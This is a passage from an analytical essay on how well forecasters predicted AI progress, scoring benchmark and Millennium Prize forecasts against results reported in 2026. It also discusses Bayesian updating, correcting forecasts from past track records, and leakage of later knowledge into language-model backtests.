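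These predictions are weaker evidence than the panel's forecasts because they came without probabilities or clear criteria. In these sites' reports, Amodei doesn't say whose code he meant, and the result could be very different for Anthropic than for programmers worldwide. "Joining the workforce" could mean a few trials or millions of automated jobs.

Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which we can't score yet. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, gave this about a 6% chance under its own definition of powerful AI. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but called for more precise ones, with intermediate steps that people could check.

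### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had been somewhat too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published medians for the end of the new year:

| Quantity | January forecast for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 24 hours | About 40 hours in November |
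| Epoch's index | 169 | 174 in November |
| FrontierMath | About 80% | 94% in September |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | Over $100 billion in July, without xAI |

She expected Epoch's index to keep rising from 154 at its recent rate of about 15 points a year, and based her FrontierMath forecast on that. Her forecast was too low, but far closer than the experts' median forecast from six months earlier, which was a FrontierMath score of 75% in 2030.

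Her time horizon forecast was out of date in less than two months. The best model in January had a horizon of just under 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth continued, the kind of compromise Todd describes. Then METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

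The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, so she also considered METR's 19 tasks that would take people more than 8 hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once. She also argued that time horizons might soon grow much faster, because people can divide a long project into parts more easily than a short task. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a year-long project by splitting it among many copies of itself. She doubted that this would fully work, since workers also need to understand the project as a whole.

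So far Cotra's revised forecast looks too high. A horizon of about 40 hours in November is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast but less than half her revised figure. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. Anyone scoring Cotra should count both forecasts, because the first shows how well she judged the year in advance and the second shows how well she reacted to a surprise.

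### Why 2025 went better than 2026

The AI Digest's respondents did well on benchmarks partly because two thirds had seen o3's results before they answered. Those who answered earlier gave forecasts for FrontierMath that were far too low, as the panel later did. Respondents who expected HLMI later did equally well, so a belief in short timelines doesn't explain the group's success. But few respondents expected HLMI after 2040, so the survey doesn't show how real sceptics would have done.

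They also had an easier year to forecast. Cotra's record is the best evidence for this because it compares the same forecaster across both years. Her benchmark forecasts were mostly too high for 2025 and too low for 2026, although she used a similar method and had another year of experience. She expected Epoch's index to rise about 15 points a year, but it rose about 20 between her January forecast and November. Even skilled forecasters would have been too low for 2026 if they had extended the pace of 2025.

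The faster pace doesn't explain all of the panel's misses. AI beat the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2026 before the year began, and in April 2026 the panel forecast slower growth in time horizons than METR had measured since 2023. The panel made its worst FrontierMath error on a question about 2030, so part of the contrast comes from comparing one-year forecasts with five-year forecasts.

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey in January 2026, which will soon allow a fairer comparison. Respondents forecast benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for the end of the year. If these forecasts also turn out too low, the year being forecast will be a better explanation than the choice of forecasters.

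## Forecasts of when AI would solve famous mathematics problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six were still unsolved in 2025, when several groups forecast how soon AI would solve one. In autumn 2026, AI, or a mathematician working with AI, solved two of the six within eleven weeks.

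### What forecasters expected

Grace's surveys asked AI researchers about "solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem". In the 2023 survey, their forecast was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat. In the December 2024 survey, it was about 2054. The forecast date moved later during a year of fast progress in AI mathematics, so the researchers may again have picked a number of years that sounded right for a very hard problem.

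Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem". The median among the 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025) was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

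Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. One sceptic cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. Sceptics thought olympiad medals were weak evidence because olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques.

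Many of the sceptics pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate is about 4% a year, which gives roughly a 20% chance of another solution by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.96^5.3 ≈ 0.19). The experts' median for 2030 was therefore about the same as a forecast that assumes the problems continue to be solved at the old rate and AI helps with the next one.

Prediction sites offered many other versions of the question. On Metaculus, one asked *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* and another, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also required a journal to publish the proof. Metaculus listed further forecasts beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). On Manifold, where people bet play money, one market asked *In what year will Artificial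 Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and another asked *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*

| Date of forecast | Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | 182 people on Metaculus | Anyone solves another Millennium problem | 58% before 2028 |
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves one | 55% in 2025–2029 |
| July 2025 | 16 people on Metaculus | AI solves one independently, and a journal publishes it | 50% by July 2036 |
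| November 2025 | 61 people on Metaculus | Anyone solves another one | 50% by September 2031 |
| November 2025 | 21 people on Metaculus | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 50% by December 2059 |
| February 2026 | Manifold | A prestigious journal publishes a Riemann proof by 2028 | 25% |

On Metaculus, 182 people gave a 58% chance of another solution before 2028, while 61 people gave only a 25% chance before October 2028. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because the later deadline should have the higher probability. The estimates seem to have depended a lot on who took part.

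A few people expected fast progress. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting AI's advances in mathematics in July 2025, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". A commenter on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. This is weak evidence of the commenter's skill, because a popular blog has so many commenters that at least one will have predicted almost any outcome.

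Hassabis came close on the date. His range ended in July 2026, and about two months later AI solved the problem he was thought to have in mind. But he had been talking about DeepMind's own work, and OpenAI solved the problem first.

### What happened

As of 1 May 2026, FrontierMath's index of open problems showed at most one solved by AI. Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* had put the chance of more than two at about 8%. Later that month, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this was the first fairly famous problem solved by a language model.

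On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute as experts in the subject.

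On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems. One proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how often prime numbers occur. If the full hypothesis is true, all the function's important zeros lie on one line. The manuscript proved that they lie at most 3/8 from that line. Mathematicians previously knew only that they were less than 1/2 away.

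On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it runs to 17 million lines. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. They confirmed that:

- the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis
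- the code compiled
- the code proved exactly that statement
- several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof.

The researchers' median date for a solution was 2054, about 29 years away, but the solution came in September 2026, after 21 months. That gives a pace multiplier of roughly 17. Someone with a 2054 median should still have allowed for an early solution. If the chance is the same each year, a 50% chance within 29 years implies about a 4% chance within 21 months (1 − 0.5^(1.75/29) ≈ 0.04). A 4% forecast of something that happened gets a Brier score of 0.92, which is a bad score.

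### Solved problems and open questions

Many of these questions haven't resolved, and some may resolve "no". The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only if a suitable outlet published it at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it. LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the institute says so. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed that a solution would have to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he put the probability at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

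For 2027, the wording reverses the verdict on these forecasts:

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Squared error if we count AI's solutions of 2026 | Squared error under LEAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

The scores in the last column assume that the Clay Institute keeps its two-year rule. Mayland scores well because he read the rules, so his score doesn't show what he expected AI to do. The experts' 10% is also hard to interpret, because some of them had noticed the rule and others presumably hadn't. Todd calls his forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but it will probably score very well if he was answering LEAP's question.

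Even a 2030 verdict on Navier–Stokes is uncertain. The Clay Mathematics Institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and a delay that long would put the Navier–Stokes verdict in late 2033. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) acknowledged that the Riemann proof had been "found and formally verified", but defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluations. The institute wants people to understand the proof, and a proof can pass Lean's checks without anyone understanding it.

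For AI to "substantially assist" under LEAP's rules, five specialists would also have to agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". This could become hard to judge for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI. The draft has problems and is far from ready, but if he repairs it, a specialist could reasonably argue that the hypothesis would have been proved anyway.

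The Metaculus question about an AI "operating independently" is stricter still. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided Claude for months, so this proof probably doesn't qualify. The Navier–Stokes solution has a better claim to independence but still needs to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Manifold market on the Riemann hypothesis allows collaboration between people and AI, but it also requires journal publication. Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He expects others to simplify the proof greatly, but unless a journal accepts a version in time, the market could resolve to "no proof" even if a proof exists.

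A question can also miss the milestone by naming the wrong company. In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 3% chance to *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* They will almost certainly be right, since Alpöge works for Anthropic. It would be a mistake to cite the 3% as a forecast that the hypothesis would survive, or its good score as evidence that traders understood the pace of AI.

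### Were the crowd's dates just old?

In July 2026, Metaculus forecast that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in the 2040s. Just before the proof, its forecast was about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks it is slightly unfair to treat these as current forecasts, because many people don't go back and update their answers. If twelve people answered 2045 long ago and never returned, and nine answered 2029 last week, the simple median of the 21 answers would still be 2045. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

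Mowshowitz guesses that the crowd's true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but still much later than 2026. More recent forecasts support him. Williams reports that superforecasters on LEAP gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that prediction markets, where traders can profit by acting on news, also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 only about a month before the proof. Old answers made the crowd's forecast later than its true expectation, but people who had seen the October results were also surprised.

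The October result on the zeros was the best clue that an AI proof might be close. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that someone at a dinner on the evening before the announcement asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. He mentioned the October result and told them not to be sure. He didn't give a date or a probability, so we can't score his answer.

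Being asked for a forecast can be evidence about the outcome. The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. In a later analysis, Claude said its main mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

### How much should one surprise change a forecast?

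Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 thinks two views of AI are equally likely. On the slow view, AI has a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem during the year, about twice the yearly chance that the researchers' 2054 date implies. On the fast view, it has a 40% chance. When AI solves one, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the fast view:

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.200 / 0.225 ≈ 89%

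A solution within the year was eight times as likely on the fast view as on the slow view, so the odds move from 1:1 to 8:1 in favor of the fast view, and the probability of the slow view falls from 50% to about 11%. If the year had passed without a solution, the probability of the slow view would have risen only to 61% (0.475 / 0.775), because that outcome was likely on both views.

The result depends heavily on the forecaster's initial probabilities. Someone who started with 90% on the slow view ends up with 53% on it and 47% on the fast view.

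The forecast for the next event changes much less than the weights on the two views. Suppose the chance of solving another problem of the same kind is still 40% under the fast view and 5% under the other. The forecaster's overall probability was 22.5%, the average of the two, and is now 0.11 × 5% + 0.89 × 40%, or about 36%. It cannot rise above 40% unless the fast view's estimate changes.

The Riemann proof should multiply the odds by less than eight, because the same recent advances in AI probably lie behind both it and the Navier–Stokes result. Once Navier–Stokes was solved, even someone who held the slow view should have expected more such results. If the probability of a Riemann proof was then 20% under the slow view and 50% under the fast view, the proof multiplies the odds by 2.5. This raises them from 8:1 to 20:1, or 95% for the fast view, rather than the 64:1 that a second factor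 of eight would give.

### Problems whose answers nobody can check

The calculation used only two views, but "fast" could mean two different things. AI might be improving quickly at everything, or only at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Suppose the forecaster splits the fast view equally between these, and both give a Millennium problem a 40% chance:

| View | Before | After AI solves a problem |
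|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 11% |
| Fast only where answers can be checked | 25% | 44% |
| Fast at everything | 25% | 44% |

The event makes general fast progress much more likely, but it doesn't help the forecaster choose between the two fast views, because it was equally likely under both.

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before any machine could prove it, so they didn't pick it because it happened to suit AI. In 2024, for example, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI capable of proving it was "not one I'd want to meet". By contrast, if a company tries thousands of problems and announces its successes, those successes are a biased sample.

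Some people replied that the hypothesis must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, accepted this but said that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. Häggström, a mathematician, agrees with Soares and argues that AI research has much in common with mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, all fields where AI has advanced quickly.

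Williams also takes seriously the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models will struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can check with certainty whether each step of a proof is valid, at little cost and as often as needed. Few other kinds of work have a similar check. AI research is somewhere in between, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method works but must pay for an experiment to do so, and no program can reliably determine which questions are worth asking.

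Models' weaker results on real office work and on METR's judgment tasks are a reason to update only partially on the Riemann proof. A forecaster who expected slow progress in AI research should probably change her mind a good deal about that research, but much less about work that depends on people's judgment.

### Betting on P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, people turned their attention to another Millennium problem, P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that the chance of an answer before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% within a week on real-money prediction markets.

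Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he also thinks the old price should have been above 5% and has no strong opinion about the new one. The two-view calculation supports his doubts about the old price. If a forecaster first thought the two views equally likely and then saw the odds shift to 8:1, her forecast could rise from 5% to at most about 9%. To reach 50%, she would have had to start at 28% or more.

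But a jump this large could be rational. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, so the Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP is solved before 2028 as if it isn't. If traders had given the Riemann proof a 3% chance of arriving by November, that would require a chance of about 30% in the first case and 1.6% in the second. The two results may not be linked that strongly, but it isn't absurd to think they are.

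The prices for different dates are harder to defend. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified solution in the 37 days left in 2026. Mowshowitz thought this too high, and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low. If the chance stayed at 16% for every 37 days, it would reach about 85% by the end of 2027 (1 − 0.84^10.9), far above the market's figure of a little over 50%. The two prices are consistent only if a solution was much more likely in the next few weeks than in later ones, for instance because a company had an unannounced proof. After November, traders had some reason to suspect this, because Alpöge's own timeline dates his general proof to 16 November, four days before he announced it.

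## How to correct a new forecast with an old record

The traders who moved P versus NP from 5% to over 50% were correcting a forecast after a single surprise. A longer record of forecasts and outcomes allows more systematic corrections, but every method assumes that the future will resemble the record in some way.

Suppose an expert says in December 2026 that a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and an 80% chance of arriving in 5 to 20 years. She has made three similar forecasts before, of 2, 4 and 6 years, and those milestones arrived after 1, 2 and 3 years. Here are six possible corrections:

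| Correction | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract her average error, 2 years | 8 years | Her errors are the same size for near and distant dates |
| Divide the wait by her past pace multiplier, 2 | 5 years | Progress will beat her forecast by the same ratio again |
| Widen her range by 31% | 10 years, with a range of 4 to 25 | Her median is unbiased, but she is overconfident |
| Give her three times the weight of a colleague who says 20 years | About 12 years | Accuracy on old questions carries over to this one |
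| Average her forecast with a trend that gives 6 years | About 8 years | The trend will continue |
| Hindcast her method and use its errors, which put actual waits at 0.5 to 1.5 times the forecast | 10 years, with a range of 5 to 15 | The method will make errors of the same size |

A hindcast is a forecast that uses only the data available at a past date, so you can score it immediately against what happened next. The table uses geometric averages because errors in dates tend to be larger for more distant events. The medians range from 5 to 12 years, so the choice of correction matters a lot.

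### Shifting dates and widening ranges

Subtracting a fixed number of years doesn't work for short forecasts. If the expert expects another milestone in one year, subtracting two years puts its arrival in the past. Dividing by the pace multiplier avoids this problem, but both methods make the forecast worse if the milestone arrives later than she expects.

Widening the range can help even when nobody knows whether the next forecast will be too high or too low. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested language models that searched for information and then gave ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the correct number. Every model was overconfident. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 managed 75.3%. If Gemini's errors follow a normal curve, its ranges would have to be about 31% wider to reach 90%.

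The 80% ranges in the AI Digest survey contained the 2025 benchmark results 81% of the time, so there is little reason to widen the respondents' next one-year forecasts.

A forecaster can also build a range from past errors. If 80% of them were smaller than 12 points, the range can run from 12 points below the new forecast to 12 points above it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a test of this idea on 23 benchmarks, with ten models' scores hidden on each. The 80% ranges contained the hidden scores about 80% of the time. Their median width was 32.3 points when the method was given five other scores on the benchmark, and 23.0 points when it was given twenty. But the hidden scores came from existing data, and the next generation's scores may differ more from the known scores than these did.

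### Weighting forecasters and blending with a trend

If the questions in a forecasting tournament are related, the winner may be a lucky gambler, so having been right before is not always a good reason to trust someone. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, before a presidential election that could go either way. If he picks a winner and makes all his other forecasts fit, he has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and is much more likely to come first than someone who gives honest probabilities. Similarly, someone who bet everything on fast progress in language models would have looked brilliant in 2026, whether or not there was good reason to be so sure.

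If a forecast's errors are unrelated to a trend's, the best way to blend the two is to weight each in inverse proportion to its typical squared error. In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while METR's trend since 2023 implied 5.9 hours. If the panel's errors are usually twice as large as the trend's, the trend should get four times the weight, which gives about 5.3 hours. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted thought statistical methods were more promising than human judgment, but saw benefits in using both.

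A forecaster still has to choose the trend. METR's exponential curve explained 98% of the variation in the time horizons of 15 record-setting models and fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reanalyses the same 15 models and proposes a competing hypothesis. A close fit to past data can't settle the dispute, because a curve that will eventually level off can look exponential for years.

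A forecaster needs a wide range even after choosing a trend. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its capability trend by three years. The result corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper warns that the trend may already have changed, because every record-setting model after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

### Testing a method on the past

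To hindcast a method, a forecaster picks a past date, applies the method to the data available then, and compares the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for many dates shows how large the method's errors usually are and whether they go in one direction.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports how quickly old data lose their value. Its method predicts a new model's capability by having AI judges compare it with older models in pairs. These are the errors for science tasks when the new models came from early 2026:

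| Age of the older models | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.25 |
| Early 2025 | 0.47 |
| 2023 | 10.39 |

The error nearly doubled when the older models came from early instead of late 2025, and was about 40 times as large with models from 2023. With models from early 2025, the method beat a simpler baseline that used the same models, but did worse than the baseline did with models from late 2025. Newer data therefore helped more than a better method. Errors in real forecasts would probably be larger, because these judges could examine the new models, while forecasters can't yet examine the models of 2028.

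### How later knowledge leaks into a hindcast

A hindcast is fair only if it leaves out everything people learned later, which is difficult even with a simple trend. For example, METR's second set of tasks raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, so a hindcast from August 2025 that uses the later figure starts 55% too high. Paleka and colleagues mention a similar problem in finance, where the energy company Enron restated several years of earnings in 2002 and many databases no longer hold the original numbers.

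The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 she couldn't yet know that it was no. Likewise, if a test in 2025 includes a question on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, a forecaster who knows the date of the test can work out that she didn't, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

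Language models make fair hindcasts much harder, because they may have read about the outcome in training. A developer usually states a training cutoff, the date when a model's knowledge ends, but it isn't a guarantee. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and said it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their November meeting. (It may have guessed, since the press had discussed a visit in October.)

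Search engines also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although people only associated the date with politics after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A model may also find old human forecasts. People had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model that matched their accuracy might have copied them.

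A small leak can badly distort a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) assumes that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which removes 1 − (1 − w)² of the squared error. Suppose a model without the leak would give 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If the leak moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the model gives 70% and its error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

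Under this model, leaks help most with surprising events that the training data covered well, which include many AI milestones. A language model that seems to have predicted the 2025 olympiad gold medals should therefore get little credit unless its training ended before they were won.

The usual check for leaks is whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models have more information about the world near their cutoff, which helps them on earlier questions without any leak.

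Zhang and Stadie recommend checking for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training ended before the events. Using these methods, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the usual check would have flagged. Hindcasts with language models can therefore be useful, but they need one of these tests. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a testing system that enforces cutoff rules, hides later information and filters out leaks, though it too relies on the cutoffs that developers state.

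### The direction of error has changed

A correction based on the famous early predictions would have made many recent forecasts worse. Someone might conclude from Herbert Simon's chess prediction that AI takes four times as long as experts expect. The December 2024 survey gave a forecast of 29 years for AI to solve a famous mathematics problem. Multiplying that by four gives 116 years, but AI took 21 months.

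Shortening a forecast because earlier forecasters underestimated progress can fail just as badly. Progress on MATH in the first year of Steinhardt's contest was about four times as fast as forecasters expected. AI 2027 put coding automation 21 months away. Dividing that by four gives September 2025, when AI was nowhere near automating coding. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project had found that progress was slower than in its AI 2027 scenario. An old record is therefore most useful for correcting forecasts by similar people about similar things.

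Recent errors also look more one-sided than they are, because a milestone forecast for 2054 may already have arrived early but can't be late until 2054 has passed. Suppose that in 2016 a forecaster expected three milestones to take 10 years each, and they actually take 5, 10 and 20 years. By the end of 2026, only two have arrived, after an average of 7.5 years, so the forecaster seems to have been too pessimistic. But the average for all three is almost 12 years, so the forecaster was slightly too optimistic. Anyone calculating an average error has to allow for milestones that haven't arrived yet.

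Levermore found that moving all the dates in the 2016 survey earlier or later worsened its score. This is a reason to leave a forecast's date alone unless there is good evidence of a bias.

### How many misses are there really?

Several misses with the same cause are weaker evidence of bias than the same number of separate ones. If n errors each have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as informative as the average of

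n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

unrelated errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which falls more slowly when the errors move together. For four errors with a correlation of 0.8, it gives 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2.

| Correlation | 4 errors count as | 40 errors count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If errors have a correlation r of 0.8, they can never count as more than 1/r, or 1.25, independent errors, so checking ten times as many adds almost nothing. The four AI results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may be a case like this, since better language models drove all of them. Nobody has measured their correlation, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but even at 0.2 the four would count as 2.5 independent errors.

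The same problem affects the weights we give forecasters. If each of four unrelated questions favors one group by 2 to 1, together they favor it by 16 to 1. If the four questions count as only 1.2 independent questions, a rough adjustment gives 2^1.2, or about 2.3 to 1. Misses from different decades and on different kinds of tasks are stronger evidence because they are less likely to have a common cause.

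### From one year to twenty

A small error in the assumed pace of progress produces a large forecast error over time. If time horizons double every 4 months and a forecaster expects 7, her forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 86 after five. A forecaster with a good one-year record may therefore still have the pace wrong by enough to make her long-range forecasts useless.

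Little direct evidence exists about forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser looked for a study without serious flaws that checked a large, varied set of them, and found none. Forecasters usually had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and the people checking the forecasts often had no baseline to compare them with. He commissioned a new study, which also proved hard to learn from.

The best research on forecasting skill, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, mostly covers shorter periods. Most forecasts in his Good Judgment Project were for one to six months ahead. In his earlier project, the published "long-term" results were mostly for three to five years. Muehlhauser found the drop in accuracy in that earlier project smaller than he had expected, though people often cite it to show that experts do little better than chance after five years.

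Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a more encouraging result. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), giving 637 grades with an average of 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technology, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

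Kott and Perconti left out vague forecasts and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". They also didn't count important technologies that the sources failed to predict, which they call a profound limitation. On the other hand, they published in 2018, so a technology that arrived in 2019 may have counted as a miss.

Kott and Perconti also describe a study by Fye and colleagues that found much lower accuracy. About 38% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of longer ones were. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required an event to arrive within 30% of the predicted wait, so a technology forecast for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by the target date, however early it came. By their rule, a prediction that AI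 would solve a famous mathematics problem by 2054 was correct. Forecasts can therefore score well under this rule even if their dates were much too late, which has been the most common error in recent AI benchmark forecasts.

Tetlock's earlier project has since produced some results for 25-year forecasts. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere notes that experts got a Brier score of 0.07 on slow-moving variables in world politics. Such a low score doesn't necessarily show skill, because if 7.6% of such events happen, someone who says 7.6% every time gets the same score. Sempere also warns that short-term questions may teach forecasters to expect little change, and that predicting no change does well only until a change happens.

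Weighting forecasters by past accuracy can mislead when the event is rare. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 0.1%. They start with equal weights, and each year we multiply each weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened. After 49 years without a catastrophe, the second forecaster has 2.6 times the weight of the first, even though the first is right. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the first moves ahead by 7.8 to 1, but by then it is too late to use the weights.

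### Why nobody can be calibrated on AGI yet

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of the field, describes a further problem with long-range forecasts of AGI. AGI is a single event that hasn't happened, so there are no resolved forecasts of its arrival from which to calculate anyone's calibration. Someone who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be poorly calibrated on a vaguer and more distant question. There are also no data to show whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more for forecasting AGI than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

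The review also cites Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts predict AI no better than non-experts, but the rest of its argument doesn't depend on this.

According to the review, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. This is in tension with the review's claim that the move to earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and computing models is a stronger signal because the methods are independent. If the errors of the three methods have a correlation of 0.5, together they provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent methods.

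The review proposes frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that a usable record builds up sooner. Organisers would track how well different types of forecasters do and look for early results that predict later ones. Eventually they might use these records to weight long-range forecasts, though the review calls this an open problem. One reason to doubt it would work is that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found almost no link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risk.

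Such tournaments would be more informative if organisers chose milestones that people with different long-range views disagree about. The review suggests that people should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If people who expect AGI soon give this an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and sceptics give it 20%, the result will shift the odds between their views by a factor of four.

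### A procedure for a new forecast

1. Write down the event, date, probability and resolution criteria.
2. Collect past forecasts of similar events, by the same people or method, over a similar length of time. Include those that are still open.
3. Group the misses by cause and estimate how many unrelated errors they amount to.
4. Look for a trend, and hindcast it using only the data available at the time.
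5. If the trend did well, average it with the forecast, giving more weight to whichever has made smaller errors. If there is no usable trend, shift the date only if several unrelated misses went the same way. Doing both may correct the same mistake twice.
6. Make the range wide enough to have contained the stated share of past outcomes.
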